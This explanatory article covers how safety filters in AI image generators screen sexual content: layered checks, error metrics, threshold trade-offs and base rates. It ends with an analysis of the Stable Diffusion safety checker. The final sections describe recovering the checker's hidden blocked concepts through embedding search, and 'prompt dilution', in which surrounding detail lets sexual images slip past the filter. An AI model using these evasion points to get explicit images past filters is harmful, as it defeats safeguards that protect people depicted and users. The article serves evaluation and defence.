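# Safety filters for sexual content in AI image generators: blocked benign prompts and missed explicit images

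## How image generators screen for sexual content

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. People use these generators through chat assistants such as ChatGPT, through interfaces that businesses build into their own products, or by downloading an openly published model and running it themselves. OpenAI reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that people make 4 billion images a week with its tools alone. Most commercial services forbid some or all sexual pictures and enforce the rule with safety filters, which are automatic checks that block a request or a finished picture.

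A filter produces a false positive when it blocks something the service's own rules allow, such as a swimwear advertisement or a diagram for a health class, and a false negative, or miss, when it lets through something they forbid. Large services run several checks in sequence, each with different information available to it.

### One request on its way through

Suppose a teacher asks ChatGPT for a labelled drawing of the reproductive organs for a biology classroom poster. The request is harmless, but it uses some of the same words as harmful ones. OpenAI described how such requests are handled in its system cards, the documents in which a developer sets out a model's risks and safeguards. The two most useful here are the *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026).

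The first check is the chat model, the language model that the teacher is typing to, which can decline to start the image tool. It can use the whole conversation, including the mention of a classroom, and it could ask what the drawing is for. But there is no picture to examine yet, and it can't confirm that the user is a teacher.

If the chat model goes ahead with the request, a prompt filter checks the text before the service makes an image. In the 2025 design, classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) examined the text and any uploaded pictures. In the 2026 design, a language model first compares the request with the service's policy, and a second model then monitors everything that goes into the generator.

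A prompt filter may receive less context than the chat model did. In the system that OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes, ChatGPT rewrote the user's words before passing them on. If such a rewrite omits the mention of a classroom, a filter that receives only the final prompt lacks the best evidence that the drawing is innocent. Even a complete prompt doesn't fully determine the picture, so better text analysis cannot eliminate every error. While building DALL·E 3, OpenAI found that some prompts a text classifier had marked unsafe produced harmless pictures, and some innocent prompts produced suggestive ones, especially of women.

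The next step, generating the image, is not itself a check, but the developer has already influenced the result by choosing the training pictures. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI removed the most explicit images and loosened the broad filters that it had used on the training data of DALL·E 2. Those filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women and biased the model against drawing women, so false positives can do harm before anyone uses the system. More recent systems also steer the output during generation. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company trained that model's slower "thinking" mode to turn a forbidden request into a permitted version of it, a method called safe completion. In the teacher's case, the generator may draw the organs as a flat diagram or as part of a realistic nude, which may affect whether the image passes the next check.

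The image filter examines the finished picture before the user gets it. It is the only check run on the actual result, so it can catch a sexual picture generated from an innocent prompt. However, it may not have the reason for the picture. A plain image classifier receives only pixels, so it gives a drawing the same score whether it is meant for a classroom wall or somewhere else. OpenAI now uses a multimodal model, which takes in both text and pictures, and trained it "to reason about prompt intent and content policies". This should help a teacher who requests a classroom drawing, provided the earlier steps preserved the intent.

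The service delivers an image if it passes every check. If a check fails, the error message often shows which one. Google Cloud, which sells access to Google's generators, marks a blocked image with the code IMAGE_SAFETY and returns a different response for a blocked prompt. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, a user who receives fewer images than requested can infer that the filters blocked the rest. Different stages can also produce conflicting results. In the thread *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem*, a developer, TKR_Josh, complained that Google's model would agree in text to make an image and then be cut off by a stock refusal. The thread does not establish the cause, but checks that use different information could produce this behavior.

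Not every product has the full chain of checks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared several products in *OVERT*, a set of test prompts for wrongful refusals. DALL·E 3 and Google's Imagen 3 filtered both text and pictures. FLUX1.1 Pro, from Black Forest Labs, relied on an external check of the finished picture. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which anyone can download, refused nothing by design, so the researchers had to attach an image checker themselves. On those last two systems, the teacher's explanation would not affect the check, which covers only the picture.

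### The kinds of filter

The oldest kind of prompt filter is a word list. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark of risky prompts, includes a list built for comparison, with 21 terms for explicit pornography, 20 for borderline pornography, and 440 for logos. A word list takes little compute to run, and anyone can inspect it. But it matches words regardless of context, so a listed anatomical term blocks a prompt for a biology poster, while a forbidden request gets through if it contains no listed term.

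Trained text classifiers rely on examples instead of a list. Developers train the classifier on prompts labelled as allowed or forbidden. It then gives each new prompt a score, and the service blocks prompts that score above a chosen threshold. Some vendors give customers access to these settings and scores. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*, for example, explains how a developer can set the level of filtering and get back rounded scores for both the input and the output.

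Many classifiers work on embeddings rather than directly on words or pixels. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a text or a picture, and similar items have embeddings that lie close together. Many filters take their embeddings from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on pictures paired with captions. CLIP puts texts and pictures into the same space, so a photograph of a dog lands near the words for it. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* covers one classifier that runs on CLIP's text embeddings and a related one that runs on its image embeddings.

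Filters can also compare embeddings directly, usually by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. Each embedding is a list of numbers that describes an arrow. The similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Q16, an image filter from 2022, holds learned embeddings for risky and for harmless content and assigns each picture to whichever is closer. The checker that Cheng and colleagues attached to Stable Diffusion compares each picture with a fixed set of unsafe concepts, most of them sexual. Both filters represent the entire picture with one list of numbers, in which a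 small detail can count for very little.

Body-part detectors avoid that problem. The best known is NudeNet, which *SafeVision* (2025), a paper on image filtering, cites as a 2019 neural-network classifier and detector of nudity. A detector draws a box around each body part it finds and gives it a label and a confidence score. The service decides which labels to forbid and how much confidence to require. Because the labels describe only anatomy, a bare breast gets the same label in a cancer-screening leaflet, a Renaissance painting and pornography. A picture can also be plainly sexual with every listed body part covered.

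The newest filters are general-purpose models that receive a written policy along with the item to judge. *AtelierEval* (2026), a study of how well people and language models write image prompts, used GPT-5.2 this way, first on the prompts and then on the pictures. The policy can explicitly allow educational anatomy, and the model can apply that exception to the teacher's request, which no word list or body-part detector can do. This method takes more computation per request, and the verdict depends on how the policy is worded.

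### Counting the errors

With any type of filter, each decision has one of four outcomes. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, 10,000 requests reach a filter and the service's rules forbid 200 of them.

| | Rules forbid the request | Rules allow the request |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter blocks** | correct block: 180 | false positive: 120 |
| **Filter passes** | false negative (miss): 20 | correct pass: 9,680 |

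Recall is the share of forbidden items that the filter catches, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Precision is the share of blocked items that were forbidden, here 180 of 300, or 60%. Over-refusal is a false positive in which a system refuses a request that its own policy allows. The filter does this for 120 of 9,800 allowed requests, or about 1.2%. The same filter is therefore wrong in 40% of its blocks and wrongly blocks about 1% of legitimate requests.

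In *AtelierEval*, GPT-5.2 flagged 2 of 7,200 prompts, and people who checked them found both safe. Precision was therefore zero, although the filter wrongly flagged only about 0.03% of prompts. Recall is unknown because calculating it requires the number of forbidden prompts, which the study was not designed to provide.

In its 2025 addendum, OpenAI uses two scores to evaluate the whole chain of checks. "not_unsafe" measures whether the system produces output that violates policy, and "not_overrefuse" measures whether it refuses a request that complies. Any single check can block an image, so adding one can catch more prohibited images but can never reduce over-refusal. If three checks each wrongly stop 1% of permitted requests, the chain stops between 1% and 3% of them, depending on how much the mistakes overlap.

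All of these figures depend on a rule about what is forbidden, and the rules differ. In 2023 OpenAI listed nudity in a medical context among the early DALL·E 3 outputs that broke its content policy. Cheng and colleagues exclude sex education and wellness from their definition of sexual content. Blocking a realistic anatomical nude for the teacher's poster would be correct under the first rule and probably a false positive under the second. Cheng and colleagues also leave adversarial prompts, which are deliberately worded to get a forbidden picture past a filter, out of their benign set, so blocking one doesn't count as over-refusal even if it looks innocent.

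The two errors also affect different people. A wrongly blocked prompt affects the user, but the most serious misses are sexual images of real people made without their consent. The person depicted is often not a customer of the service and may learn of the image only after others have shared it. OpenAI warned in its 2.0 card that, without safeguards, greater realism could make sexual deepfakes (fabricated images of real people) more convincing.

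False positives mostly affect users whose ordinary work involves bodies, such as health educators, artists and clothing sellers. In *Nano Banana Pro suddenly blocking non-NSFW ecommerce underwear images with IMAGE_SAFETY error*, a seller, hm_park, reported that Google's image model had begun to block underwear product pictures at the final stage, even with the most permissive settings and prompts that used to work. Each wrongful block is a small loss, but at 4 billion images a week, one per thousand would come to about four million a week. OpenAI has treated wrongful blocks as a problem since at least March 2025, when *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by its head of model behaviour, described a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards preventing real-world harm.

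### Where the layers came from: DALL·E 3

OpenAI was already using the layered design for DALL·E 3 in October 2023. It combined refusals by ChatGPT, classifiers on the user's messages, word lists, prompt rewriting, and a final image classifier. Testers had shown that harmless words could produce forbidden images, which OpenAI saw as a general weakness of input classifiers and a reason to use several layers.

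The card gives unusual detail on how OpenAI built the image classifier. A CLIP image encoder, left unchanged, fed a small model that produced the score. To label the training pictures, OpenAI first ran a text classifier over the prompts and gave each picture its prompt's label. Many labels were wrong because prompts marked unsafe often produced safe pictures. OpenAI then rescored the pictures with a Microsoft image-recognition service, had people check a sample of 1,024, and used that sample to choose the cutoff score for relabeling the rest.

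The classifier also had difficulty with pictures that were harmless except for one small area. OpenAI made training examples of these by pasting a sexual image over 20% of a harmless one. It also pasted harmless patches into harmless pictures so that the classifier would not just learn to detect pasting. Finally, it scored three overlapping crops of each picture instead of only the centre, and kept the highest score.

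On 64 hard pictures, many with small offending areas, the first version of the classifier caught 1 and the last caught 50. Cleaning the labels raised the count from 7 to 24, a larger gain than the pasted examples later produced, from 31 to 41. Cleaning also did the most to reduce wrongly flagged pictures. On a separate test set, the share of permitted pictures flagged fell from 22.3% to 10.4% over the whole project, with most of the drop achieved once OpenAI had cleaned the labels. A test set can contain many borderline cases, so 10.4% is not an estimate of how often users were wrongly blocked. Recall, the share of prohibited pictures caught, barely changed on the same set, from 88.9% to 88.1%.

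Instead of blocking a picture that the classifier flagged, OpenAI's system could run the prompt again and use the classifier's score to steer the new picture away from sexual content. The user could then get a tamer picture rather than an error message. With this method, prompts chosen to provoke unintended suggestive pictures did so 0.7% of the time. OpenAI said it would keep experimenting with its thresholds to find settings that controlled the risk without lowering picture quality.

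## What moving a filter's threshold can and cannot change

The threshold is the easiest part of a filter to change, because a developer can move it without retraining anything. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models called the Columbia Convening, gives the usual advice that adjusting the threshold can help a developer avoid over-filtering and still keep some safety benefit. This is true, but lowering the threshold to catch more forbidden items also blocks more permitted ones. How many more depends on how well the filter's scores separate the two groups. A model with invented numbers shows how large the increase can be.

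### Two overlapping groups of scores

Suppose a filter gives every request a score. Permitted requests average 0 and forbidden ones average 2. Within each group, the scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the group lies within 1 point of its average. Because the two curves overlap, a swimwear advertisement and a forbidden request in mild language might both score 1.3, and no threshold can treat those two differently.

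With the threshold at 1, halfway between the average scores of permitted and forbidden requests, the filter blocks about 16% of permitted requests and misses about 16% of forbidden ones. To miss only 1% of forbidden requests, a service has to lower the threshold to about −0.33, below the score of the average permitted request. The filter then blocks about 63% of permitted requests. If the service instead limits wrongful blocks to 1% of permitted requests, it misses 63% of forbidden ones.

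Suppose a better filter gives forbidden requests scores around 4 instead of 2. If its threshold is set to miss 1% of them, it blocks about 5% of permitted requests. The table shows the share of permitted requests blocked for different miss rates and different gaps between the average scores of permitted and forbidden requests.

| Misses accepted | Averages 2 apart | Averages 3 apart | Averages 4 apart |
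|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 24% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 36% | 8.8% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 25% | 4.7% |

Changing the threshold moves a service up or down one column, while moving to the right requires a better filter. Further down a column, each reduction in misses blocks more permitted requests. In the first column, cutting misses from 20% to 10% blocks an extra 11 percentage points of permitted requests, while cutting them from 5% to 1% blocks an extra 27 points for a much smaller reduction in misses. A service that is already strict therefore gains little by becoming stricter, but would gain a lot from a filter that separates the groups better.

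OpenAI's work on the DALL·E 3 image classifier roughly halved the share of permitted test images that the classifier flagged and left recall almost unchanged. In the statistical model, the distance between permitted and prohibited images grew from about 2.0 to about 2.4. No change of threshold could have produced this result, because a higher threshold would also have lowered recall.

### The ROC curve

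A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a filter's recall against its false-positive rate, the share of permitted items it blocks, at every possible threshold. For the groups 2 apart, the curve passes through 50% recall at a 2% false-positive rate, 84% at 16%, and 98% at 50%. The curve rises because lowering the threshold raises both rates, as the encyclopedia entry *ROC Analysis* states. Changing the threshold moves the filter to another point on the same curve, while a filter that separates the groups better has a higher curve.

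The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen forbidden item scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one. A filter that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect filter has an AUC of 1. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the AUC is 0.92 when their averages are 2 standard deviations apart and 0.998 when they are 4 apart.

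The AUC helps distinguish a badly placed threshold from a poor filter, which can look identical in a count of errors. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025), a paper on detecting forbidden images during generation, compared several filters on 100 sexual prompts and 100 captions of everyday photographs. OpenAI's Moderation API, a general text classifier, sorted 58% of them correctly, and Latent Guard, a filter for image prompts, sorted 57%, both barely better than guessing. But OpenAI's classifier had an AUC of 0.87, while Latent Guard's was only 0.67. OpenAI's classifier ranked the prompts fairly well but had a threshold that didn't suit this test, so moving the threshold would help it much more than it would help Latent Guard.

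Even the better filters blocked many harmless captions when their thresholds were set to catch 95% of the sexual prompts. Latent Guard blocked 76% of the harmless captions, OpenAI's classifier 44%, and GuardT2I, another filter for image prompts, 36%. The table above gives the same 36% for groups 2 apart.

The paper's own detector blocked 26% of the captions, even though they described ordinary scenes. It analyses the generator's predicted noise, not the prompt, at the fifth of 50 steps, while the picture is still forming. The comparison favours this detector somewhat, because its training examples came from the same two collections as the test prompts. Prompts for swimwear or anatomy are more like the forbidden group than these captions are, so the detector probably blocks them more often.

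Image filters also flag permitted pictures and miss explicit ones. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) tested three moderation systems, with the threshold at 0.5, on 1,500 generated pictures that people had labeled, about 12% of them as sexually explicit. OpenAI's system had 98.2% precision and 30.4% recall. Amazon's Rekognition had 64.7% precision and 70.7% recall. These figures imply that OpenAI's system wrongly flagged about one permitted picture in 1,300, and Rekognition roughly one in 19.

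Rekognition had the highest recall, but OpenAI's system had a higher AUC, 0.92 against 0.83. Much of the OpenAI system's low recall therefore comes from a high threshold, and lowering it should catch many of the explicit pictures it missed. Google's ShieldGemma had an AUC of 0.50, so its scores for sexual content were no better than chance on these pictures, and changing its threshold would not help.

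A filter with a high AUC can still perform poorly in use, because AUC averages over thresholds that no service would choose. The invented filter with an AUC of 0.92 misses 63% of forbidden requests when its threshold is set to block only 1% of permitted ones. The ROC curves of two real filters can also cross, so the filter with the lower AUC can be better at the false-positive rate a service will accept.

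*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that changing the threshold reduced misses much more for one monitor than for another. The study tested monitors that guard a chat model against many kinds of harmful requests, so its figures don't carry over directly to sexual images. It counted misses among 344 requests that the chat model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. When Karne let the monitors wrongly flag 10% of ordinary prompts instead of 0.1%, WildGuard's misses fell from 298 to 39, while Llama Guard 3's fell only from 338 to 272.

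### Choosing a point on the curve

The curve shows the possible trade-offs, and choosing among them requires judging how bad each error is. Let C_fp be the harm from a wrongful block and C_fn the harm from a miss, and assume that correct decisions do no harm. Let p be the probability that a given request breaks the rules.

Blocking the request does harm only if it was permitted, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × C_fp. Letting it through does harm only if it was forbidden, so the expected cost of that is p × C_fn. Blocking is the cheaper choice when p × C_fn is larger than (1 − p) × C_fp. Solving for p gives the rule:

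block when p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If a miss and a wrongful block are equally bad, the filter should block any request that is more likely forbidden than not. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the filter should block any request with more than a 1% probability of being forbidden. It will then be right to block even requests that are 98% likely to be innocent. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general form of this rule and notes that a bank can rationally decline a large card payment even when the payment is most likely legitimate.

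In the card example, the cost of a mistake also varies, since approving a fraudulent payment loses the amount of that payment. The harm from sexual images varies too. A fabricated nude of a recognisable person does more harm than one of someone who doesn't exist, so by the cost rule the filter should apply a lower threshold to the first. A service with a single threshold for all sexual content has to be too lenient with the first or too strict with the second.

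The rule requires a real probability, and a filter's score often isn't one. A common reason is that the training data contains a different share of forbidden prompts than real traffic does. The detector in *Seeing It Before It Happens* was trained on 1,400 forbidden and 1,400 clean prompts, so its scores are at best accurate for traffic in which half the requests are forbidden. Elkan proved a formula for correcting this. If only 1% of real traffic is forbidden, the odds that a request is forbidden, before looking at it, are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the formula divides each score's odds by 99. A score of 50% then means a probability of 1%, and a score of 90% means about 8%.

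A developer who trains a filter on equal numbers of forbidden and allowed requests and leaves the threshold at 50% has made a judgment, perhaps without noticing, about how bad a miss is compared with a wrongful block. If 1% of the requests the filter receives in use are forbidden, that threshold is right for someone who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block.

This also changes how strict a ratio of 99 to 1 is. If the groups are again 2 apart and 1% of requests are forbidden, the best threshold at that ratio is 1, the halfway point, where the filter misses 16% of forbidden requests. The heavy weight on misses only offsets the rarity of forbidden requests. If the service treated both errors as equally bad, the best threshold would rise to about 3.3, where the filter would wrongly block only one permitted request in 2,000 but miss 90% of the forbidden ones.

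Measuring the filter cannot determine how many refused swimwear advertisements are as bad as one fabricated nude of a real person. Somebody has to decide that, and two services that decide differently will run the same filter at different thresholds without either having made a technical mistake.

### When violations are rare

The base rate, the share of requests that are forbidden, is probably low on a general-purpose service. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1% of them forbidden, and its filter has 98% recall and blocks 2% of permitted requests. This filter would be better than any in the tests above.

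The filter blocks 9,800 of the 10,000 forbidden requests and misses 200. It also blocks 19,800 of the 990,000 permitted ones. Its precision is 9,800 out of 29,600, or 33%, so about two of every three blocks are mistakes.

Better recall would barely improve precision, which would be only 34% even if the filter caught every forbidden request. To make nine blocks in ten correct, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 2% to about 0.11%. Precision also depends on the traffic. The same filter would have a precision of about 84% if a tenth of the requests were forbidden, and about 5% if one in a thousand were.

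Axelsson described this problem in computer security in 2000, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson's example is a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to break-ins. Even a detector that caught all 20 could raise a false alarm on only about one in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. The base-rate fallacy is the error of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is.

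Axelsson worried that the security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms. An image filter blocks automatically, without anyone having to respond to an alarm. Low precision matters more if the service uses blocks for other purposes, such as suspending accounts or choosing cases for human review. A user with a permitted request has more reason to care about the false-positive rate, which is 2% in this example, than about precision.

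Low precision doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong, either. If each wrongful block does 1 unit of harm and each miss does 99, the filter's 19,800 wrongful blocks do 19,800 units of harm and its 200 misses do another 19,800, for a total of 39,600. With no filter, the 10,000 forbidden requests would have done 990,000 units. If the scores form bell curves like those above, no other threshold would result in less harm, even though most of the blocks are mistakes.

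The error rates measured in a recent test of a commercial text filter imply the same fall in precision. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, which screens messages for fraud, gambling harm and bullying. The study was commissioned and did not cover sexual content. About half the messages in the English test sets were harmful. In three of the six categories, the filter wrongly flagged 1.7% to 4.3% of harmless messages, and its precision was 96% to 98%. If only 1% of messages were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of 18% to 36%.

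In the other three categories, the filter flagged no harmless messages, so its measured precision was perfect. But each of those sets held fewer than 120 harmless messages, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.2%. At that rate, and with recall at the low end of its range, precision at a 1% base rate would be only about 20%. When violations are rare, high precision requires a very low false-positive rate, and a test needs thousands of permitted items to establish one.

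Even low error rates produce many errors at the largest services. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026) reported that the company's image tools were producing more than 3 billion images a week. The number of requests screened may differ, since a blocked request produces no image and one request can produce several. As a rough guide, if 3 billion requests a week went through the filter in the worked example, it would wrongly block 59.4 million of them and miss 600,000. Cutting both error rates by 90% would still leave about 6 million wrongful blocks and 60,000 misses a week.

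### Several filters in a row

Suppose a request is blocked if either of two filters flags it. Each filter catches 90% of forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 2% of permitted ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both filters miss a forbidden request 1% of the time (10% of 10%). About 96% of permitted requests pass both (98% of 98%), so about 4% are wrongly blocked. A third filter of the same kind would cut misses by another factor of ten, to 0.1%, and add roughly two percentage points to wrongful blocks, for a total of about 6%.

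Using two filters this way blocks fewer permitted requests at the same miss rate, provided the filters' mistakes are unrelated. The weak filter whose groups lie 2 apart blocks 63% of permitted requests when it has to miss no more than 1%. Two such filters with unrelated errors can each miss 10% and together miss only 1%, while blocking 42% of permitted requests. Adding the two scores and applying one threshold to the sum lowers that to 31% at the same miss rate, because a request with slightly suspicious scores on both filters can then count for more than one with a suspicious score on only one. If the second filter is a copy of the first, it adds no information, and the system still blocks 63%.

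Real filters fall between these cases, since many learn from similar examples and have trouble with the same items. Karne tested all 21 pairs of seven monitors, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. When a flag from either monitor counted, the pairs flagged between 1.5% and 1.9% of those prompts, less than 2% because some false positives overlapped. The best pair missed 108 of the 344 hard requests, while the best single monitor missed 153.

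Nearly all of that improvement could have come from moving one threshold. The best pair flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts, and when Karne loosened the best single monitor's threshold to flag 1.8% too, that monitor had 116 misses. When Karne limited each pair to flagging 1% of ordinary prompts in total, no pair that flagged whenever either monitor did beat the best single monitor, and a stack of all seven monitors did worse, with 184 misses. Averaging the two monitors' scores helped in one of the 21 pairs, reducing misses to 133.

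Fifteen of the 21 monitor pairs missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. Karne's choice of test items may have added to this, because the requests used softer wording that had already got past the chat model and may be hard for every monitor to catch. Image services that combine a prompt filter with an image filter have one advantage over these pairs, because the two filters examine different things. A second filter that reads the same prompt is closer to a copy of the first.

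Whether the extra false positives are worth accepting again depends on how much harm they do. *MONET* (2026), a collection of captioned pictures for training image generators, used three detectors of sexual content and removed a picture if any of them flagged it. This took out 1.19 million pictures that had passed an earlier check, and left 118.6 million. The builders accepted some false positives to reduce misses, which is reasonable when one lost picture hardly matters and no user is waiting for it. But if the detectors wrongly flag one kind of picture more than others, the generator learns less about that kind, as happened with pictures of women in DALL·E 2.

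### The assumption of fixed traffic

This arithmetic assumes that prompts do not change in response to the filter, so the two groups of scores stay the same when the threshold moves. Elkan's correction explicitly makes a similar assumption: the base rate may change, but the mix of items within the forbidden group and within the permitted group must not.

The mix of prompts can differ even when users haven't changed their behavior. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of one collection of everyday chat prompts. On a second collection, the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6%. A false-positive rate from a vendor's test set may therefore be wrong by a factor of two or three for a particular service, and Tuzhykov advises platforms to measure the rate on their own traffic.

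A change in the mix of requests is harder to correct for when the filter itself causes it, because users who adapt their wording lower the scores of forbidden requests towards those of permitted ones. If the average score of forbidden requests falls from 2 to 1 in the model above, a threshold of 1 misses 50% of them instead of 16%. To get back to 16%, the service would have to lower the threshold to 0, which would block half of all permitted requests.

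## The Stable Diffusion safety checker, examined from its code

Most companies keep their filters' thresholds and scores secret, so outsiders can only count which requests get through. But anyone can read the code and thresholds of the safety checker for Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI made public in August 2022. The checker, an image filter, replaces a finished picture with a black square if the picture seems sexual. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) used the code and thresholds to give the first published analysis of how a public filter works.

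The researchers had almost no documentation, so they had to work out the checker's behavior from its source code, which Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, distributes in a software library called Diffusers. The developers had added the checker to the model's limited test release only three days before the public launch, without describing what it blocked or how often it was wrong.

### From picture to verdict

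After Stable Diffusion generates an image, the checker uses CLIP's image encoder to convert it into an embedding of 768 numbers. The checker also stores 17 fixed embeddings for concepts the developers wanted to block, which they made by running short English phrases through CLIP's text encoder. The embedding of a nude image should be close to the embedding of the phrase for nudity. This method needs only a list of phrases and a threshold for each, not a set of labelled images.

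For each concept, the code takes the cosine similarity between the picture and the phrase and subtracts that concept's threshold. If any of the 17 results is above zero, the checker blocks the picture. This works like 17 filters in a row, except that the tests' mistakes overlap far more than those of separate filters would, because all 17 use the same embedding and many of the phrases are near-synonyms.

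The 17 thresholds run from 0.18 to 0.22, and nine of them are 0.19. They are low on a scale that goes up to 1 because CLIP keeps its text and picture embeddings in somewhat separate regions of the shared space, so even a good caption scores well below 1 against its picture. A similarity of 0.19 means an angle of about 79 degrees, and all the thresholds fall within little more than two degrees of each other, so small changes to a threshold matter.

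Before these tests, the code compares the picture with three more embeddings, called "special care" concepts, all of which describe children. If the picture matches any of them, the code makes the filter stricter by adding 0.01 to the picture's result for each of the 17 main concepts, which has the same effect as lowering every threshold by 0.01. The paper's pseudocode swaps the match and no-match cases, but Hugging Face's *safety_checker.py* shows the correct logic.

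The same file contains a general adjustment, set to zero by default. In a comment beside it, a programmer warns that a higher value gives a stronger filter "at the cost of increasing the possibility of filtering benign images". This lets whoever installs the checker choose how strict it is, but the developers gave no error rates to guide that choice. The thresholds came from human judgment. Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme* describes them as a "hand-engineered weight" for each concept.

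### Recovering the hidden concepts

The developers published the 17 embeddings but not the phrases behind them. According to the readme, they hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. When Rando and colleagues asked, the developers instead said they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content.

There is no simple way to turn an embedding back into words, but anyone with the same version of CLIP can turn words into embeddings and compare them with the stored ones. The researchers did this with a long list of candidates, including the 10,000 most common English words, profanities, names of body parts and the names of popular Reddit forums. A similarity of 1 meant they had found the phrase. People recover weak passwords from their scrambled form in the same way, and both methods work because there are few plausible answers. The computation took about a minute on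 one graphics card. When the hidden phrase had several words, the highest-scoring single words were often enough to guess it.

The search recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly and found close matches for the other two, with similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. After the paper came out, the researchers learned that a plain list of the concepts was already public in a little-known repository belonging to LAION, the organization whose image dataset was used to train Stable Diffusion. The list confirmed the results and supplied the two missing phrases.

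All 17 concepts were sexual. Some named nudity or a part of the body, and others were labels such as "nsfw" (not safe for work), "uncensored" and "18+". None concerned violence or gore, and violent pictures passed the checker in the researchers' tests. That is correct behavior for a filter meant to stop only sexual pictures, but the name "safety checker" suggests a wider purpose, and developers who installed it in 2022 had no documentation explaining that violence needed a separate filter.

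Rando and colleagues argued that developers should publish such lists, along with a filter's known failures. Secrecy, which is meant to keep people from learning what to avoid, would have helped very little here because the search worked so quickly. The checker's main weakness also doesn't depend on which phrases are on the list.

### Harmless pictures blacked out

In the paper's clearest false positive, Rando and colleagues asked for pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of 15. When they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. They don't say how many tries each replacement got. If each also got 15, a gap as large as the one between Trump and any one of the others would occur by chance about once in 900 times, so the name very probably made the difference. The rate is much less certain, because with only 15 tries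 the true share of blocked Trump pictures could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%.

All the blocked pictures that the paper reproduces passed the threshold for "nsfw", and some also passed those for "uncensored" and "18+". People attach these labels to pictures, but the labels don't describe anything visible in them. CLIP learned from pictures and their captions, so it may have associated Trump with such labels for reasons unrelated to bare skin. If so, a higher threshold for "nudity" would not have helped, but removing the vaguer labels from the list might have. The researchers also found that some abstract images landed close to the concept of nudity. They didn't search for these cases systematically, so the examples show that such errors exist but not that they are common.

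Stöckl (2022) generated a much larger set of pictures for *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion*, using as prompts the dictionary definitions of 26,204 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. The checker blacked out 4,620 of the 262,040 pictures (ten per noun), or 1.76%, which gives a rough upper limit on how often it blocked pictures by mistake. Some of the blocked pictures, such as those for "system clock", were plainly mistakes.

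The 1.76% counts every black square, and the nouns included some sexual slang, so some of the blocks were correct. The rate of wrongful blocks was therefore at most 1.76% and probably lower. Dictionary definitions of objects also don't resemble what people usually request, and the rate would probably be higher for pictures of swimwear than for pictures of clocks. At Stöckl's six seconds per picture, the 4,620 black squares took nearly eight hours of computing time.

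A black square doesn't show whether the checker made a mistake. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis (2022) describes getting one for a harmless prompt about dolphins. CVPR Daily, a conference magazine, mentions that a plain request for a picture of an Asian woman could produce one too. In the second case, the generator may have drawn a nude because it had learned from web pictures. If so, the checker was right to block the image, and the mistake was the generator's. The code calculates a score for each concept, which would help to identify the cause, but it returns only a yes or no. Rando and colleagues published a tool that shows which concepts a given picture matches.

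Schramowski and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, chose not to use the checker to measure how often a generator made inappropriate pictures, citing its "high false positive rate". They still considered it suitable for warning users and for keeping possibly inappropriate pictures off the screen. A user who gets a black square by mistake can try again, but such mistakes make a researcher's count of inappropriate pictures inaccurate.

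In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared the checker's decisions with human labels. They measured both kinds of error together with the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is high only if both are high. On sexual content, the checker scored 0.83 for real photographs and 0.73 for AI-generated pictures, the kind it was built to screen. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.73 would mean that about a quarter of its blocks were wrong and that it missed about a quarter of the pictures it should have blocked. On the generated pictures, GPT-4V, a general-purpose model that can interpret images, scored 0.83, and the body-part detector NudeNet scored 0.60.

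### Prompt dilution

Rando and colleagues found that the checker blocked many straightforward requests for nudity but often missed sexual content in pictures that also contained a lot of other detail. One such request got through about half the time. This effect, which they called prompt dilution, happens because the checker represents a whole picture with one embedding.

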